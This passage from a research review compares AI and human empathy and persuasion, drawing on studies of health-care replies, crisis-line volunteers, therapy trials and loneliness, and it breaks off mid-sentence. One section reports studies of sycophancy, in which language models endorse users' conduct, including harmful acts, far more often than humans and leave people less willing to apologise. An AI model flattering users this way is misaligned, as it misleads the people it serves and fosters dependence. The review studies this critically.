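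Results from debt collection are much less favourable to AI. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, even though humans had taken over some of the AI's calls after six days. These results could differ from those of the debate experiments because the callers were speaking, the borrowers had real money to lose, or the AI was an older model.

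Persuaders outside a laboratory also have to get someone's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks this is difficult and that changing an existing view is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found little sign of any. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about AI's skill in conversation, because advertisements aren't interactive and many other things affect elections.

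Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. In one campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. Even if the AI moved everyone who replied by 13 points, the average change across all the targeted voters would be about 0.2 points. The low reply rate limits AI's effect on an election, but it doesn't show that human canvassers would do better, because they would need replies too.

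## Empathy in writing: how AI and human replies are rated

Tests of AI empathy mostly measure how caring a reply seems to a reader, who is rarely the person who needed the comfort. Persuasion researchers, by contrast, can measure how far a listener's opinion moved.

### The standard experiment

Researchers take messages in which people describe a problem or some news from places such as internet forums, or write the messages themselves. Humans and an AI system reply to the same messages. Raters, who usually don't know who wrote each reply, then score it on a scale such as 1 to 5. They may rate how empathetic the reply is, or they may rate compassion and responsiveness (whether the reply shows understanding, validation and care) separately. In some experiments, raters also choose the better of two replies, which gives a win rate.

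Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early comparison of AI and human replies in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They drew 195 questions at random from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations.

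The physicians were giving free advice to strangers and didn't know anyone would rate their empathy. The 4.6% therefore describes forum answers better than doctors' conduct with their patients. Later researchers have tried to find a fairer human comparison group.

### Crisis-line volunteers against GPT-4

Ovsyannikova and colleagues wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. In two of their four experiments, the human replies came from the five crisis-line volunteers, who had answered an email that the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto sent to all its crisis responders. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and raters saw one human and one AI reply at a time. The compassion score was the average of a rater's answers to three questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

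| Experiment | Human authors | Raters | AI's lead, author hidden | AI's lead, author disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five selected laypeople | 54 | 0.58 | |
| 2 | Five selected laypeople | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Five crisis responders | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Five crisis responders | 58 | | 0.50 |

Telling raters who wrote each reply cut the AI's lead by more than half in both experiments that tested this, but didn't eliminate the lead. In the third experiment, raters chose the AI's reply over the crisis responder's 74% of the time when they didn't know who wrote each one and 62% when they did. (The next section covers how labels affect people seeking support.) The AI's lead was larger for bad experiences (0.71) than for good ones (0.51). In the fourth experiment, where raters also scored responsiveness, the AI was furthest ahead on caring and only slightly ahead on understanding.

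Ovsyannikova and colleagues report a standardised effect of *d* = 0.73 for the first experiment. It is based on how much the AI's lead varied from rater to rater, so it doesn't measure the share of human authors the AI outperformed.

The crisis responders performed about as well as the laypeople, though the result for crisis responders sounds much stronger. The laypeople were the five of ten online participants whose replies students and research assistants had ranked highest. In a supplementary comparison, raters scored these five no lower than the crisis responders and preferred neither group. Either training adds little to a single written reply, or a single written reply doesn't use what the training teaches. In both cases, beating the crisis responders at this task is weak evidence about who would do better on a crisis line.

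### Fifteen comparisons with health professionals

The review by Howcroft and colleagues covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, which used real patients' questions and human replies from staff ranging from surgeons to reception nurses. AI was rated significantly higher for empathy in 13 of the 15. Across the 13 studies with usable data, all of which tested ChatGPT, its average lead was 0.87 standard deviations. The lead was 1.03 for GPT-4 (95% interval 0.71 to 1.35) and 0.51 for the older GPT-3.5 (−0.14 to 1.16), so the four GPT-3.5 studies don't establish a lead.

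These averages combine very different results. The studies' estimates ranged from 0.99 in the humans' favour to 2.08 in the AI's favour, in a comparison with hospital staff who answer complaints. The interval for GPT-4 reflects only the uncertainty about the average. The 95% prediction interval for a new GPT-4 study, calculated from the review's figures, runs from about −0.1 to 2.1, or from almost no difference to a very large AI lead.

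Dermatologists were the only humans to outperform the AI. In one study, physicians rated the dermatologists' messages as more empathetic than GPT-3.5's. Non-physicians did too, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other study, researchers counted empathetic phrases instead of asking for ratings. The dermatologists used more in total than Google's Med-PaLM 2, though the AI used more that expressed compassion. The researchers noted that nobody had instructed the model to be empathetic, but this was also true of studies in which the AI did better.

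The specialty may not be the reason. The study with the physician raters was also one of only two in the review in which clinicians answered their own patients and had access to their records. In the other, GPT-4's lead over a mixed group of clinicians and staff was 0.48, well below the average lead. Two studies are too few to prove it, but they suggest that professionals do relatively better when they know the person they are writing to.

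Another weakness is that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, most of them with only one question. The exception used the CARE scale, a ten-item questionnaire about how a clinician relates to a patient. In that study, GPT-3.5 led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, or 0.15 standard deviations. The study used only four patient emails, so the small lead might reflect those emails or the older model as much as the better scale.

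None of the pooled studies tested a current model. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on health questions from Reddit. Replies tagged as coming from physicians received significantly more negative ratings than the AI replies for empathy and every other quality except the use of references. Assessors were satisfied with GPT-5's empathy less often than with Gemini's. However, the human replies were the same kind of forum answers that Ayers and colleagues used, so the study extends the earlier result to new models without improving the comparison.

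### Palliative physicians, with cancer patients as judges

A trial with cancer patients was a harder test because it compared AI with palliative physicians, who specialise in serious illness and whose work involves a lot of talking to frightened people. The AI and the physicians worked from the same writing instructions, and the researchers standardised the length of the statements. Each patient compared two brief statements about a cancer diagnosis, and the researchers told half the patients who had written them. Veeva's listing of the trial, *Patient preferences in empathetic communication by AI vs human authorship*, gives 202 participants.

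According to the Center to Advance Palliative Care's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, 72.4% of the patients preferred the AI's statement to the physician's. The analysis identified positive language as a possible reason. Patients may find such language comforting, but a palliative physician may deliberately avoid it so as not to raise false hopes. We can't tell from patients' preferences which statement would serve them better a month later.

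Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, also asked people with cancer to rate replies to patients' questions about the disease. The 45 raters also found the chatbots more empathetic than the physicians. In both studies the raters had first-hand experience of the illness, which answers the objection that raters can't imagine the patient's position, but they were still rating replies that weren't written for them personally.

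### Longer replies, hurried doctors and a reliable formula

In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies were significantly longer than the physicians'. Readers may take length as a sign of effort, so an AI that writes effortlessly could score higher for empathy by writing more. One study in the review by Howcroft and colleagues tested this with questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full-length replies scored significantly higher for empathy than those of the surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not (*p* = 0.125). The study was small, so it may have missed a real advantage for the brief replies.

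Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide more informative evidence in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They hired writers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. They gave the writers no word limit but told the three AI models to use at most 150 words, which GPT-4 Turbo exceeded.

| Author | Average words | Average empathy rating |
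|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 234 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |

Length can't explain these results, because the humans wrote as much as GPT-4 Turbo and far more than the other two models. Haste is also unlikely to explain them, since the humans were paid and wrote at length. But the AI's lead was about 0.4 standard deviations, less than half the average in the health-care studies. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the smaller lead fits the view that short, hurried human replies account for some, but not all, of the AI's lead in health care.

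Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, give some support to the idea that haste explains the physicians' lower ratings. They had lay people rate the replies from Ayers and colleagues' study, and coded what the replies contained. They found, among other differences, that the chatbot seemed less hurried. This is an advantage for a patient choosing where to send a question, but it makes the comparison a flawed test of whether AI is more skilled at empathy, because the physicians could have written more with more time.

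Longer replies don't always do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of questions about medicines, physicians outperformed ChatGPT with a median reply of 77 words, compared with ChatGPT's 186. The study's three evaluators also had to say which answers came from the chatbot, and they recognised 209 out of 210. If raters elsewhere can do this, many supposedly blind raters know which replies are the AI's. That would probably make the AI's lead look smaller than it is, given how much disclosing AI authorship reduced that lead in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study.

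If length isn't the whole explanation, the content must matter. Gueorguieva and colleagues identified ten tactics for expressing empathy, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice and sharing a similar experience, and marked where each appeared in the replies. A typical AI reply restates the person's situation and validates the feeling, then gives advice and information, and then alternates between reassurance and more advice. This template matched 83 to 90% of the AI replies and 40% of the hired writers'. In a second study, with newer models and popular comments by Reddit users, it matched 60 to 83% of the AI replies and 6% of the human ones. The second study is the better test because the researchers developed the template on the first set of replies.

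In the first study, the models and the hired writers favoured the same tactics for consoling people, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but the models used the popular ones nearly every time. This fits the wisdom-of-the-crowd explanation, which *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* also puts forward. Human replies are more varied and therefore include more bad ones. People also sometimes claim to have had a similar experience. In the first study, 17% of the hired writers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did this, but none of the models' replies did.

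Low empathy ratings for people's replies don't necessarily mean that the writers felt little empathy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, describe a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but fail to express it. Personalised feedback from a language model helped people express it better. Human scores for written empathy therefore depend on how much practice the writers have had, and an AI that outscores untrained writers may not outscore the same people after training.

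The single-message format probably also favours the template. Someone who gets only one reply can't tell that the next one will have the same structure. A question can't be useful in this format either, because nobody will answer it. The models in the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues asked a question in at most 11% of their replies and gave advice in 89 to 99%. In a conversation, a good listener would often ask first and advise later, or not at all. The hired writers gave advice nearly as often as the models (89%), so the format may distort human replies too.

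### Whether the raters are good judges

All these results depend on the people giving the ratings. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such people judge empathy. Three experts, a large group of laypeople and three AI models answered the same questions about 200 text conversations in which one person supported another. The questions came from four sets of criteria and covered 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions or encouraged them to say more.

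The measure of agreement was weighted kappa,

*κ* = 1 − *D*<sub>observed</sub> / *D*<sub>chance</sub>,

where *D*<sub>observed</sub> is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same conversation, and *D*<sub>chance</sub> is what that average would be if the scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Comparison | Median kappa across the 21 qualities |
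|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median | 0.60 |
| Laypeople with the experts' median | 0.33 |

(The paper's discussion section gives 0.20 for laypeople, but its detailed results support 0.33.)

Gemini seems to agree with the experts as well as they agree with one another, but the comparison slightly favors Gemini because the median of three experts is steadier than any single expert, and so easier to agree with. Laypeople had the same advantage and still agreed with the experts far less. The result therefore supports the claim that Gemini judges expressed empathy more like an expert than laypeople do, but three experts are too few to establish that it is as good as experts in general.

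Experts agreed well on whether a supporter asked questions or gave advice, which are both visible in the text. They agreed much less on whether a reply showed understanding, with a median kappa of 0.29 for one version of the question and 0.43 for another. The health-care studies usually measure "empathy" with a single question, which combines both kinds of judgement.

Laypeople also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one layperson thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. When one supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different, the experts thought this brushed the problem aside, while laypeople's interpretations ranged from dismissive to validating. Kumar and colleagues suspect that laypeople give credit for good intentions.

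Lay raters' generosity distorts the AI's measured lead only if they are more generous to one side, because raising both sides' scores by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. Credit for good intentions would probably help clumsy human replies most, so lay ratings would understate the AI's lead. But laypeople might also overrate fluent reassurance. The supporters in these conversations were human, so we can't tell from this study which bias is larger. A researcher could find out by having experts and laypeople rate the same mixture of human and AI replies.

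The experts' ratings are open to question too. One of the four collections included ratings by the people who had received the support. On six qualities, laypeople agreed with these recipients more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and laypeople may just share a habit of giving high scores. Still, expert ratings measure whether a reply follows the principles of good support, and they match recipients' ratings too poorly to show how the reply felt.

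Raters can also reward a fault. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, study co-author Matthew Groh warns about "over-validation". An AI might avoid a hard truth by telling someone "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you". A rater who knows only one side of the story can't tell whether this is true, and the reply will score highly on a scale that measures validation.

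### Tests with an answer key

Tests of emotional intelligence have answers marked as correct, so scores don't depend on raters' tastes. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five of these tests to six AI models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. Each question describes a situation and asks what the person feels or what would be the best thing to think or do. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

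Those people were mostly university students, with one group of online workers. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the same tests, two of them shortened, to new online participants, who averaged 62%. The shares exceeded in the table are estimates that depend on people's scores following a bell curve.

| Test | AI average | Original sample (share exceeded) | New sample (share exceeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
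| Managing emotions (STEM) | 78% | 52% (over 99%) | 69% (74%), short form |
| Understanding emotions (STEU) | 78% | 60% (92%) | 63% (88%), short form |
| Mixed emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | 85% | 67% (84%) | 68% (89%) |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work (GECo) | 86% | 56% (over 99%) | 54% (over 99%) |
| Managing others' emotions at work (GECo) | 75% | 45% (95%) | 54% (92%) |

On most of the tests, the choice of sample barely matters. On STEM, it changes the claim from "better than nearly everyone" to "better than about three people in four", though the short form contains only some of the questions, and those may be easier. "Better than most people" holds on all five tests with either sample. None of the samples consisted of therapists or other specialists, so the results don't show that AI is better than most experts.

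The main objection is to the answer keys. Experts chose the correct answers for STEM, and those for the other tests come from psychological theories of emotion and conflict. One STEM question concerns a man whose new colleagues are unfriendly. His options include working hard, leaving the job, seeing his own friends after work, and making an effort to talk to people. The conventional answer is easy to guess, and a language model trained on a vast amount of advice should be very good at guessing it. In real life, the best choice might depend on something the question leaves out, such as whether the colleagues are bullying him, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for noticing that.

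The models may also have seen some of the questions, since the full lists for three of the tests are available online. But this can't easily explain the whole result, because the models did best on the questions about regulating emotions at work, which are under copyright.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. On average, the new versions were as hard as the originals, within an equivalence margin of *d* = 0.2. But scores on some tests differed greatly between versions, in both directions. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's version of STEM and 69% on the original, but 47% on its version of the mixed-emotions test and 68% on the original. ChatGPT can write plausible questions about emotions, but this result doesn't show that it can control how difficult they are.

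Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions, which they connect with cognitive empathy. They also note that people who are tired, upset or distracted often fail to use what they know, whereas an AI can apply its knowledge every time. But choosing the best of four or five responses is easier than thinking of one, and the test supplies a clear summary of the situation, which a distressed person may not be able to give.

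## Whether higher-rated empathy helps the person who receives it

A study of supportive replies can measure how a reply reads to other people, how it feels to the recipient, whether the recipient would choose that helper again, and whether the recipient is better off later. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister, and a chatbot tells her that she did nothing wrong. Other people may find the reply warm, she may feel comforted, and she may return to the chatbot after the next quarrel. But if she was at fault, the reply may have discouraged her from making the apology that would have ended the quarrel.

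AI has its clearest lead in third-party ratings. Experiments on recipients give a more mixed picture.

### The same reply with a different label

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. When they believed a human had written the reply, they found it more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Participants who suspected that the supposed human author had used AI also found the reply less empathic.

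The effect is moderate. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports *d* = 0.34 for the first of the nine studies. At that size, a random person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 60% of the time. Zhao repeated the study with 272 participants and a newer model, and found *d* = 0.47. Ratings averaged about 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, so people still thought highly of replies they attributed to AI.

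Labelling a reply as AI-written lowers ratings of some parts of empathy more than others. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person's welfare. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to replies that emphasised understanding, but replies that emphasised sharing or caring seemed less empathic when labelled as AI. Zhao's results lean the same way, with the smallest gap for understanding. The first of Rubin's nine studies did not show this pattern, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that labels matter at all.

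The pattern makes sense. Recipients can check whether a reply shows an understanding of their situation by comparing it with what they know. But "I feel for you" is a claim about the author, and the label identifying the author as human or AI is nearly all the evidence recipients have about the author.

### Rating the AI higher and choosing the human

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose who would comfort them. Participants repeatedly picked from two decks of cards, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a caring reply from the source they picked. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, they described six experiences of their own, chose a human or an AI to respond to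 each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

| Study | Participants | Human authors | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Five undergraduate assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 | 196 students | Undergraduate assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 (feeling heard) |
| 3 | 195 students | Highly rated laypeople and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 (feeling heard) |
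| 4 | 148 online, own experiences | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 (feeling heard) |

People prefer to receive empathy from humans but rate the AI's replies higher when they read them, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox." The preference for humans is consistent but mild. In the fourth study, 48% of participants chose a human for most of their experiences, 26% chose AI for most, and 26% split their choices evenly. Cameron says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that frequent AI users did not tend to be more willing to choose AI.

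The AI's lead in ratings depends heavily on who wrote the human replies. The third study used the replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected. People who imagined themselves as the recipients rated the AI's replies only about 0.2 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale. That lead was smaller than the one on a five-point scale from third parties who knew who had written each reply. The AI's replies also had no reliable lead over these human replies in how authentic they felt or how connected readers felt to their author.

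These ratings have a selection problem, because participants rated a human reply only when they had chosen a human. If they saved their most painful experiences for humans, the people replying had a harder task than the AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) avoided this problem in an earlier experiment by asking people about a complex situation in their lives and randomly assigning each of them a human or an AI reply. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, although people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. Recipients therefore rated AI replies higher even when they couldn't choose who replied. In both studies, however, the human replies came from strangers who wrote only once, so neither study shows how AI compares with a friend.

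### A bias to remove, or part of what empathy is worth

One view, based on Perry's argument about the effort human empathy takes, is that the label effect reflects a real difference between human and AI empathy. Desmond Ong, a psychologist and one of Rubin's co-authors, told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people also builds relationships they can draw on later. If this is right, a blind comparison hides information that the recipient has good reason to want. Consistent with this view, many participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies chose to wait for a human reply when an AI reply was available immediately, and some waited just for a human to read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

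*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a response to Perry, argues that the value of empathy depends on more than the recipient's attitude to its source. A parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts that it is genuine, and therapy could help people who avoid it because they dislike psychologists. Attitudes to AI may also change. On this view, the label effect is a prejudice that disadvantages recipients, who may mark down replies that would help them.

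Evidence on effort partly supports Perry. In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the humans'. This counts against the idea that people discount AI because its warmth is effortless, though participants may have been answering as if the AI were a person. But perceived effort mattered more when the author was human. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with a rise of 1.00 points in rated empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies.

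Labelling a response as AI lowers ratings of care more than ratings of understanding. This is also evidence against pure prejudice, because a general dislike of machines should lower both equally. The two positions may each be right about different needs. Someone who wants an accurate reading of their situation loses out if they dismiss a good one because of its label, so a blind comparison suits that need. Someone who wants another person to care isn't making a mistake by rating the AI lower. A fair test of how people will respond to an AI service uses true labels, because an honest service can't reproduce ratings that depend on people thinking the AI is human.

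### How flattery raises the ratings

An AI can also make people feel supported by agreeing with them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than humans. This seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points across three sets of texts:

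- On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's conduct in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models' rate was 48 points higher.
- On posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.
- On statements about harmful conduct, such as lying about sending documents or faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the conduct in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

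The human rate in the forum result is zero only because Cheng and colleagues selected posts whose writers the community had condemned. A model that answered at random would side with half of those writers, so a test also needs posts where the community sided with the writer to separate leniency from poor judgement. The advice result is better evidence of leniency, but its human replies came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, and a person's friends might be less blunt. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

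Cheng and colleagues then measured the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online opinion had gone against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot's instructions, given in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, were to treat the person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered participants scored.

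| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, label varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1 to 7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply (1 to 7) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence (0 to 7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
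| Willingness to use the adviser again (1 to 7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred and trusted the adviser that left them less willing to make amends, and they wanted to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not been flattered.

Without a neutral condition, the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism that made people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and an apology isn't always the right outcome. The imagined disputes avoid this second problem to the extent that public opinion can settle who was at fault, and they showed larger effects.

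Participants who thought the adviser was an AI rated the advice lower and trusted it less, but flattery did not have a detectably smaller effect on their judgement of the dispute. The lower ratings suggest that part of the label effect is a general distrust of AI, since participants were rating advice, not an offer of shared feeling.

Flattery raises preference ratings because the person seeking support tells one side of the story, enjoys hearing that they were right, and rates the reply before finding out what follows from it. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so the models learn to produce more of what people rate highly. This effect is large enough to matter when comparing AI with humans. In the live chats, flattery raised rated quality by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, while the AI's whole lead in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study was 0.26. The two studies addressed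 different questions, and Cheng and colleagues compared extremes, so this doesn't prove that flattery produced the lead, but researchers have to rule it out.

A test could include situations where the person seeking support was clearly in the wrong, and score separately whether each reply considers the other people involved. The flattering replies considered other people significantly less often. If the AI's lead in those situations disappears once raters take this into account, the AI was better at pleasing people than at supporting them.

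### Trials that measure symptoms

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model tested Therabot. *The Digital Mirror* reports that Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied a month of treatment in 210 patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Patients who used Therabot improved more than a control group on a waiting list. This is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no help, but it can't show that Therabot is as good as or better than a therapist, because no therapists treated the control group.

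A waiting list is also a weak comparison. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that gave adults with social anxiety a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test anxious thoughts and face the situations they fear. Most participants also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. Those who took the course scored 13.6 points lower than the waiting list on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, a large effect (*d* = 1.23). But participants who worked through the course alone did about as well as those who received feedback, although this estimate is imprecise. This suggests that a self-help course can produce much of the benefit that a waiting-list trial would attribute to a helper.

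The trial is also one of the few that compare AI directly with human therapists. Its 263 participants were divided among six groups. Four groups received feedback from either an AI or a human and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it came from. The other two were the self-help group and the waiting list. The human feedback came from three licensed psychologists and ten psychology students in their final semester of clinical training. A psychologist reviewed every AI message before it was sent but didn't change any.

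| Question | Result (points on the 68-point scale) |
|---|---|
| How much worse did people do with AI feedback? | 1.15 (95% interval −3.62 to 5.91) |
| How much worse did people do if told that the feedback was from an AI? | −0.73 (−5.52 to 4.06) |
| How much worse did people do with feedback than with self-help? | 0.96 (−4.69 to 6.60) |

Hlynsson and colleagues decided beforehand to call the AI no worse than the therapists if they could rule out a deficit of 3.32 points. They could not, because the interval extends to 5.91. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped early, and only 96 of the 176 people assigned to feedback completed the final measurement. The result is inconclusive, though the best estimate of the difference is close to zero. Hlynsson and colleagues also acknowledge that if feedback adds little to the course, good and bad feedback will produce similar results in the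 trial.

Before this trial began, 74% of the people screened rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback, while 14% rated it as more credible with AI feedback. Yet whether participants were told the feedback came from a human or an AI had no detectable effect on their symptoms or their relationship with the helper. This is only weak evidence that labels don't matter in therapy, because many participants did not believe what they were told. Those told that a human was writing to them gave an average rating of 46.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human).

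Human counsellors looked better than a chatbot in a smaller trial with live conversation. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned 90 anxious young adults in China to a chatbot, a human counsellor or no treatment. The treated groups had two one-hour text sessions a week for four weeks. The counsellors were undergraduates with three months' training, and they pretended to be AI so that both treated groups would expect the same thing.

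Anxiety fell by 3.6 points on a 21-point scale with the counsellors and by 1.9 with the chatbot, but neither group did significantly better than the untreated one. Participants rated the benefit of the human sessions much higher, at 63.7 against 54.0 on a scale from 15 to 75. They described the AI as formulaic and less able to pick up on emotion. This is the reverse of the usual result for single written replies, and the label can't explain it. The length of contact might, since people have eight hours to notice formulaic replies. But the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, and Huang and colleagues chose this group of participants for analysis after the larger project had begun, so the trial provides little evidence about today's AI.

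Most other trials don't compare the AI with a person. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled comparisons with control groups and found a moderate reduction in depression (*d* = 0.40, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.62) and almost none in anxiety (0.03, from −0.09 to 0.15). *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with assessment alone. That design can show whether a chatbot built for therapy helps more than a general one, which a comparison with a waiting list can't.

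### Loneliness and dependence

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

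Nobody had selected the fellow students for their empathy, and there is no reason to think raters would have rated their texts higher than the chatbot's in a blind comparison. The students may have helped more because a fellow student can become a friend or introduce someone to other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. It also cites a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger, and more than journaling. Both results could be right if a conversation with AI gives relief at the time but doesn't leave people less lonely two weeks later.

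Evidence on longer use is more worrying but doesn't establish cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a longitudinal experiment in which heavier chatbot users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. But loneliness could lead some people to use chatbots heavily, and even an experiment can't rule this out unless the researchers assign the amount of use at random.

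Why people use AI may also matter. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that older adults who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. A single survey can't show whether the dependence or the loneliness came first. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, reports that dependence and loss of human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but finds that nobody has yet measured how much harm AI causes across the population.

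### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether AI supports people better than humans do, researchers would need to randomly assign people in distress to an AI or a human helper for live conversations over several weeks. The human helpers should be trained volunteers if the claim is about crisis lines, and practising therapists if it is about therapy. There should be enough of them that one or two poor ones don't determine the result. A third group taking a self-help course would show whether either kind of helper does more good than the course. Participants should know whether their helper is an AI or a human, because they would know in real use.

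After each session, participants would rate how well the helper had understood them. At the end of treatment, they would say whether they wanted to continue with that helper or switch. Six months later, assessors who don't know which group each participant was in would measure symptoms, loneliness, dependence on the helper and time spent with other people. If someone had sought help because of a conflict, the assessors would also ask whether it had been resolved, and if possible ask the other person too. The researchers could then check whether the helpers with the best session ratings also had the best client outcomes.

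The trial would have to be larger than those run so far. With the Swedish trial's margin of 0.3 standard deviations, an 80% chance of showing that an equally good AI is no worse than the humans requires about

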